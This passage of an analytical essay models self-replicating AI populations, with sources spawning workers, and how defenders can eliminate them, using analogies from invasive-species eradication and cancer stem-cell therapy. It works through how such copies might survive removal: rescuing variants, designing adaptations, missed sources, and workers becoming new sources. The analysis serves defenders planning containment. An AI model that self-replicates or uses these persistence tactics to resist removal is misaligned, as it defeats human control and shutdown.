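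A rescuing variant may already be present when the attack begins. By Orr and Unckless's approximation, existing variants are more likely than new ones to save a population if they make up more than u/r of it, which is 1% here. Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, add that small populations can be safer than medium-sized ones if the variant was slightly harmful before the attack. Such a variant can spread to every member of a small population by chance, while selection keeps it rare in a larger one.

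B could therefore be lucky. But with this error rate, drift would need about 10,000 generations to produce the pattern that Tanaka and Wahl describe. Even if all ten sources had the variant, they would have only an 18% chance of survival by the same approximation, because ten slowly growing lineages can all die out by chance. Sources that keep running until someone removes them would be less likely to die out this way.

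If copying is exact, u is zero, and so is the chance of rescue by copying error in both populations.

Almost no evidence supports the assumed error rate. In Hintze's first lineage of small trained models, none of 60 offspring carried a change that left it able to reproduce. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 5%. If 5% of new sources carried a rescuing variant, B's chance of survival would be 63%, so the experiment can't distinguish a population that almost never adapts from one that usually does.

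### Sources that design their variants

Now assume that copying is exact but that B's sources together design five variants a day, each with an independent 1% chance of working. After ten days they have tried 50. The chance that at least one has worked is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%.

The chance passes 50% after 14 days. This calculation doesn't include the number of workers, although workers could raise the chance by testing designs or suggesting better ones. A's copies could design variants too, so this ability doesn't come from dividing the work.

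Treating the designs as independent is generous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the sources have misunderstood the problem and none of their designs can work, and otherwise each design has a 2% chance. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of success after ten days falls to 32% and can never exceed 50%, however long the sources keep trying. A's identical copies would probably have the same limitation.

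### Removing workers or removing sources

Assume that each source makes 100 workers a day, or 1,000 in total, and that defenders remove 10% of workers a day. If P is daily production and m is the share removed,

workers tomorrow = workers today × (1 − m) + P.

The number of workers stops changing when removals equal production, which happens at P/m, here 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000. The table compares ways of increasing the pressure, assuming that nothing replaces a removed source and that the remaining sources don't speed up production.

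| Defender's action | Workers after 7 days | Workers after 30 days | Eventual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Remove 50% of workers a day | 2,060 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Remove nine sources | 5,300 | 1,380 | 1,000 |
| Remove all ten sources | 4,780 | 420 | 0 |
| Remove all ten sources and 50% of workers a day | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Removing every source eliminates the population in about three months, while attacking the workers leaves 2,000 of them indefinitely. But attacking the workers looks more than twice as effective after a week, and it remains the more effective action for about 15 days. A defender who judged the actions after a week would therefore choose the wrong one.

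In *Determining Duration of HER2-Targeted Therapy Using Stem Cell Extinction Models*, Riley, Zhou and colleagues (2012) found a similar delay in a model of breast cancer treatment. They simulated 10,000 tumour cells, of which 100 were stem-like cells that produced the rest. When a drug killed mainly the stem-like cells, those cells died out after 77 days on average, but the others took about three years.

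Removing nine of the ten sources may achieve much less than the table suggests. The remaining source makes 100 copies a day, and if it could set up nine of them as sources, production would be back to normal the next day.

The attack on workers would eliminate A in about 18 days if each copy in A makes one new copy every ten days, the rate that balances the original 10% loss. Removing 50% a day would then shrink A by 40% a day. B survives because the attack doesn't reach its sources. But A would also survive if each of its copies could speed up to making more than one new copy every two days.

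*Potential effects of incorporating fertility control into typical culling regimes* describes a similar contrast in a model of wild pigs. When no pigs could enter from outside, intense culling eliminated slow-breeding populations but not fast-breeding ones. When pigs could enter, immigration overwhelmed the effects of culling at any breeding rate. B's workers resemble the populations with immigration, since their replacements come from sources the attack doesn't reach.

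### Finding all ten

Assume that one search has an 80% chance of finding each source, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.8^10, or 11%, and the search misses two on average. For a 95% chance of finding all ten in one search, the defender would need a 99.5% chance of finding each.

Repeated searches help a great deal if they are independent. The chance of finding all ten rises to 66% after two searches, 92% after three and 98% after four. Eight searches would give about the same chance of finding all 10,000 copies of A. A thousand times as many targets therefore requires only twice as many searches, provided that no copies multiply between searches.

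Independence may be unrealistic here too. If all ten sources are on similar machines, a search method may find either all of them or none. In the extreme case, the first search has an 80% chance of finding all ten, and repeating it adds nothing, so the defender would need a different method.

The defender may also not know how many sources there were. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley, 2023) reviews the kind of calculation that ant eradication teams use, in which each search that finds nothing raises the estimated chance of success. Suppose that after the first search the defender estimates an 11% chance that no source remains. That estimate rises to 38% after one more search that finds nothing, 75% after two, 94% after three and 99% after four.

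This method is deliberately cautious because it assumes that the first search missed at most one source, and several missed sources would be easier to detect than one. If each of the original ten had an independent 20% chance of escaping the first search, one further search that found nothing would raise the chance of success to 61%, rather than the 38% this method gives.

Ramsey and colleagues report that teams often declare success at 95% or 99%, but point out that any such threshold is arbitrary. *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* uses the same two levels and also calculates when the cost of more monitoring outweighs the risk of stopping too soon. If wrongly declaring B eliminated cost 1,000 times as much as a search, stopping after six further searches that found nothing would be cheapest. The cost ratio is another assumption, but it would probably be high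 for a population that one missed source could rebuild.

### When workers can become sources

Now assume that every worker in B is a latent source, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting to act as a source each day.

Suppose the defender removes all ten sources and then stops searching for new ones. With 10% of workers removed a day, a worker runs for ten more days on average, so the 10,000 workers have 100,000 days of running time left in total. About ten of them will become sources in that time. The chance that none will is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Removing 50% of workers a day would reduce the expected number of new sources to two, but the chance of none would still be only 14%.

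The defender does much better by continuing to search for sources. Assume that new sources make 100 workers a day but no other sources, and that a daily search has an 80% chance of finding each source. A new source lasts 1.25 days on average and makes 125 workers. Those workers run for a total of 1,250 worker-days, and an average of 0.125 of them become sources. Each source therefore leads to fewer than one new source on average, and the population dies out.

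Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result.

| Chance that a worker becomes a source each day | Searches for sources | Workers removed per day | Successors per source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Daily | 10% | 0.125 | Dies out |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every 30 days | 10% | 2.25 | Can recover |
| 1 in 1,000 | Daily | 10% | 1.25 | Can recover |
| 1 in 1,000 | Daily | 50% | 0.25 | Dies out |

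If each source could also make other sources directly, even one a day would be enough for the population to recover, since a source lasts 1.25 days.

Riley and colleagues found a similar result in their tumour model, where ordinary cells could turn back into stem-like ones. When 1 in 10,000 ordinary cells turned back each day, continued treatment of the stem-like cells eventually eliminated the tumour. When 1 in 1,000 did, the tumour could grow if the drug didn't also harm the ordinary cells.

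Breaks in treatment matter for the same reason. *The Therapeutic Implications of Plasticity of the Cancer Stem Cell Phenotype* (Leder, Holland and Michor, 2010) modelled a drug given for 30 days and then withheld for 30. The more readily other cancer cells became stem cells, the more the tumour recovered during each break.

Leder and colleagues also found a case where leaving the stem cells alone worked better in the long run. Their model limits the total number of stem cells, so existing ones kept drug-resistant ones from multiplying. Killing the existing stem cells made room for the resistant ones. This would apply to AI sources only if they competed for the same limited machines.

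A population can return after losing its known sources even if it had no latent ones. *A Mathematical Model of Average Dynamics in a Stem Cell Hierarchy* lists other reasons why a tumour may regrow after treatment aimed at its stem cells. Some stem cells may have survived, the tumour may have contained a second kind of stem cell, or intermediate cells may be able to divide enough to rebuild it. The AI equivalents would be a missed source, a separate group of sources, and workers that can make copies for a few rounds. The defender would need to know which of these had happened, because searching harder for the original kind of source would help only with the first.

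### Which results depend on the assumptions

Some results hold for almost any values. If B had a million workers instead of 10,000, its chance of rescue by copying error would still be 0.2%, as long as the workers sent nothing back. Removing only workers can't eliminate B while its sources keep producing, because P/m is never zero. Copying errors give A 1,000 times as many rescuing variants as they give B at any error rate above zero.

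A loses that advantage if copying is exact, and B may adapt faster if its sources design useful variants while A relies on errors.

The number of copies a defender has to remove is the least certain result. The table shows how little evidence supports the main assumptions.

| Assumption | Value used | Closest available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a copying error produces a useful variant | 1 in 10,000 | No workable changes among 60 offspring in Hintze's first lineage |
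| Chance that a designed variant works | 1% | None |
| Workers made by each source | 100 a day | From Anthropic's estimates, less than one a day on a TV box and about 500 to 1,100 on an H100 processor |
| Workers removed | 10% a day | About 17% a day when internet providers cleared Mirai infections |
| Chance that a search finds a source | 80% | None for AI; 80% is a recommended level for dogs searching for ants |
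| Chance that a worker becomes a source | 1 in 10,000 a day | None for AI |

The last assumption has the largest effect on what a defender must do. Removing the ten sources once would have a 95% chance of being enough only if each worker's daily chance of becoming a source were below about 1 in two million. This would be very hard to establish by watching the workers, because a defender would have to observe all 10,000 for nearly 600 days without seeing one become a source. Even that would be misleading if workers became sources only after losing their existing ones, as termites do when they lose their king and queen. Checking whether the workers have the weights and the copying software would be more informative.
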